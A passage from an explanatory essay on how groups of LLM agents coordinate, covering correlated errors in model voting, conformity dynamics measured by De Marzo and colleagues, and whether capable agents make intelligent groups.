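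These were small models, with at most eight billion parameters, and the prompt gave them no reason to agree with anyone. De Nobili warns that wording the prompt differently could change the balance. The method is more useful than the numbers because it can show whether a group's order comes from interaction.

The same problem affects votes. Three models that are each wrong in 20 percent of cases would all be wrong in 0.8 percent of cases if their errors were independent, but in 20 percent if they always made the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of the same model that had to judge a teammate in the card game Hanabi, and found that all three were wrong far more often than they would be with independent errors. The main cause was that some teammates are hard for any observer to judge.

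Using models from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, those from different companies were about as likely to share errors as those from the same company. Combining leading models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, worked best.

De Nobili suggests that agreement does count as evidence when it comes from the agents' influence on one another, but such influence doesn't make the group's answer more likely to be true. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how one early, confident and wrong message can spread until most of a group repeats it. The group has still coordinated, which is all that matters for a flock, since any common heading will do.

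### Conformity can hold a group in place

Strong influence can also keep a group away from the choice it would normally make. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from environmental policy to pizza versus pasta. A typical run has 50 copies of a model. The program picks one copy at a time, shows it all the others' opinions and prompts it to choose one of the pair. The agents have no memory. Each one sees the opinions of the whole group, so the rule isn't local.

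The chance that an agent picks opinion A followed almost the same curve for nearly every model and topic:

$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{1 + \tanh[\beta\,(m + h)]\big\}.$$

$m$ is the share of agents for A minus the share for B, $\beta$ is the strength of conformity, and $h$ is the model's preference for A. (De Nobili's formula describes the same curve in different notation.)

For example, when $\beta$ = 2 and $h$ = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69 percent of the time, and the group moves towards A. But if 95 percent of the group already supports B, an agent chooses A only about 6 percent of the time, and support for B stays at roughly 94 percent. With a slightly stronger preference ($h$ = 0.3), the same group would drift to A.

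Groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, kept a large starting majority on some opinion pairs but not on others. When groups started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to "gender self-identification". When 45 of the 50 agents started with "biological sex classification", virtually every group ended with that opinion. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, the groups returned to renewable energy whatever the starting split. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where Gemma could be held away from its usual choice, compared with about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

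De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 agents that always supported the second opinion on gender. The other 50 agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the team removed the 35. The team calls this effect collective memory, and it also occurs in the simulated fish schools of Couzin and colleagues.

The "misalignment" in the paper's title means that a group departs from the choice it makes when it starts evenly divided, which need not be the better one. The term doesn't refer to headings here. For example, a group stuck on pasta is misaligned if it normally chooses pizza. Testers can't predict what a group of an agent's copies will do from the agent's answer when it is alone, but they can use its answers to different majorities, because the curve predicted fairly well which groups would stay stuck.

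### Do capable members make an intelligent group?

The lattice of Opus 5.5 agents arguably passes the test of Krause, Ruxton and Krause. No agent could remove a conflict beyond its own neighbours, but by interacting they removed all of them. However, the agents failed alone only because Wang restricted what they saw, whereas a single shiner cannot find the dark even without restrictions. A single Opus 5.5 that saw the whole lattice could presumably write out a correct pattern in one reply, while the group needed 22 rounds of 81 queries, or 1,782 in all.

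LLM agents are also far more versatile than boids. The same models switched from choosing roles to sharing a track when given a new prompt, while a boid would have needed new code. Opus 5.5's argument for rolling the die took account of what a neighbour would do, which Kirsh counted among the things that require concepts. On Legg and Hutter's account, this is evidence of intelligence in the individual agents rather than the group, since each agent shows it in a single query. Each agent made its own decision, as a locust does when it chooses between two bands.

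More capable members didn't reliably produce a better group. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, but its lattice froze with as many conflicts as that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus 5.5 stood out because of one habit that happened to suit the task. Greater ability may even harm groups whose agents copy each other, because De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models tend to follow the majority more closely.

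Capable members can contribute more when each knows something the others don't. Zou and colleagues also tested this by dividing the text needed for a task among agents that could message only a few others. With plain messages, groups of 16 succeeded 75 percent of the time, but groups of 64 succeeded only 14 percent of the time. The learned local rule raised the success rate for groups of 64 to 58 percent.
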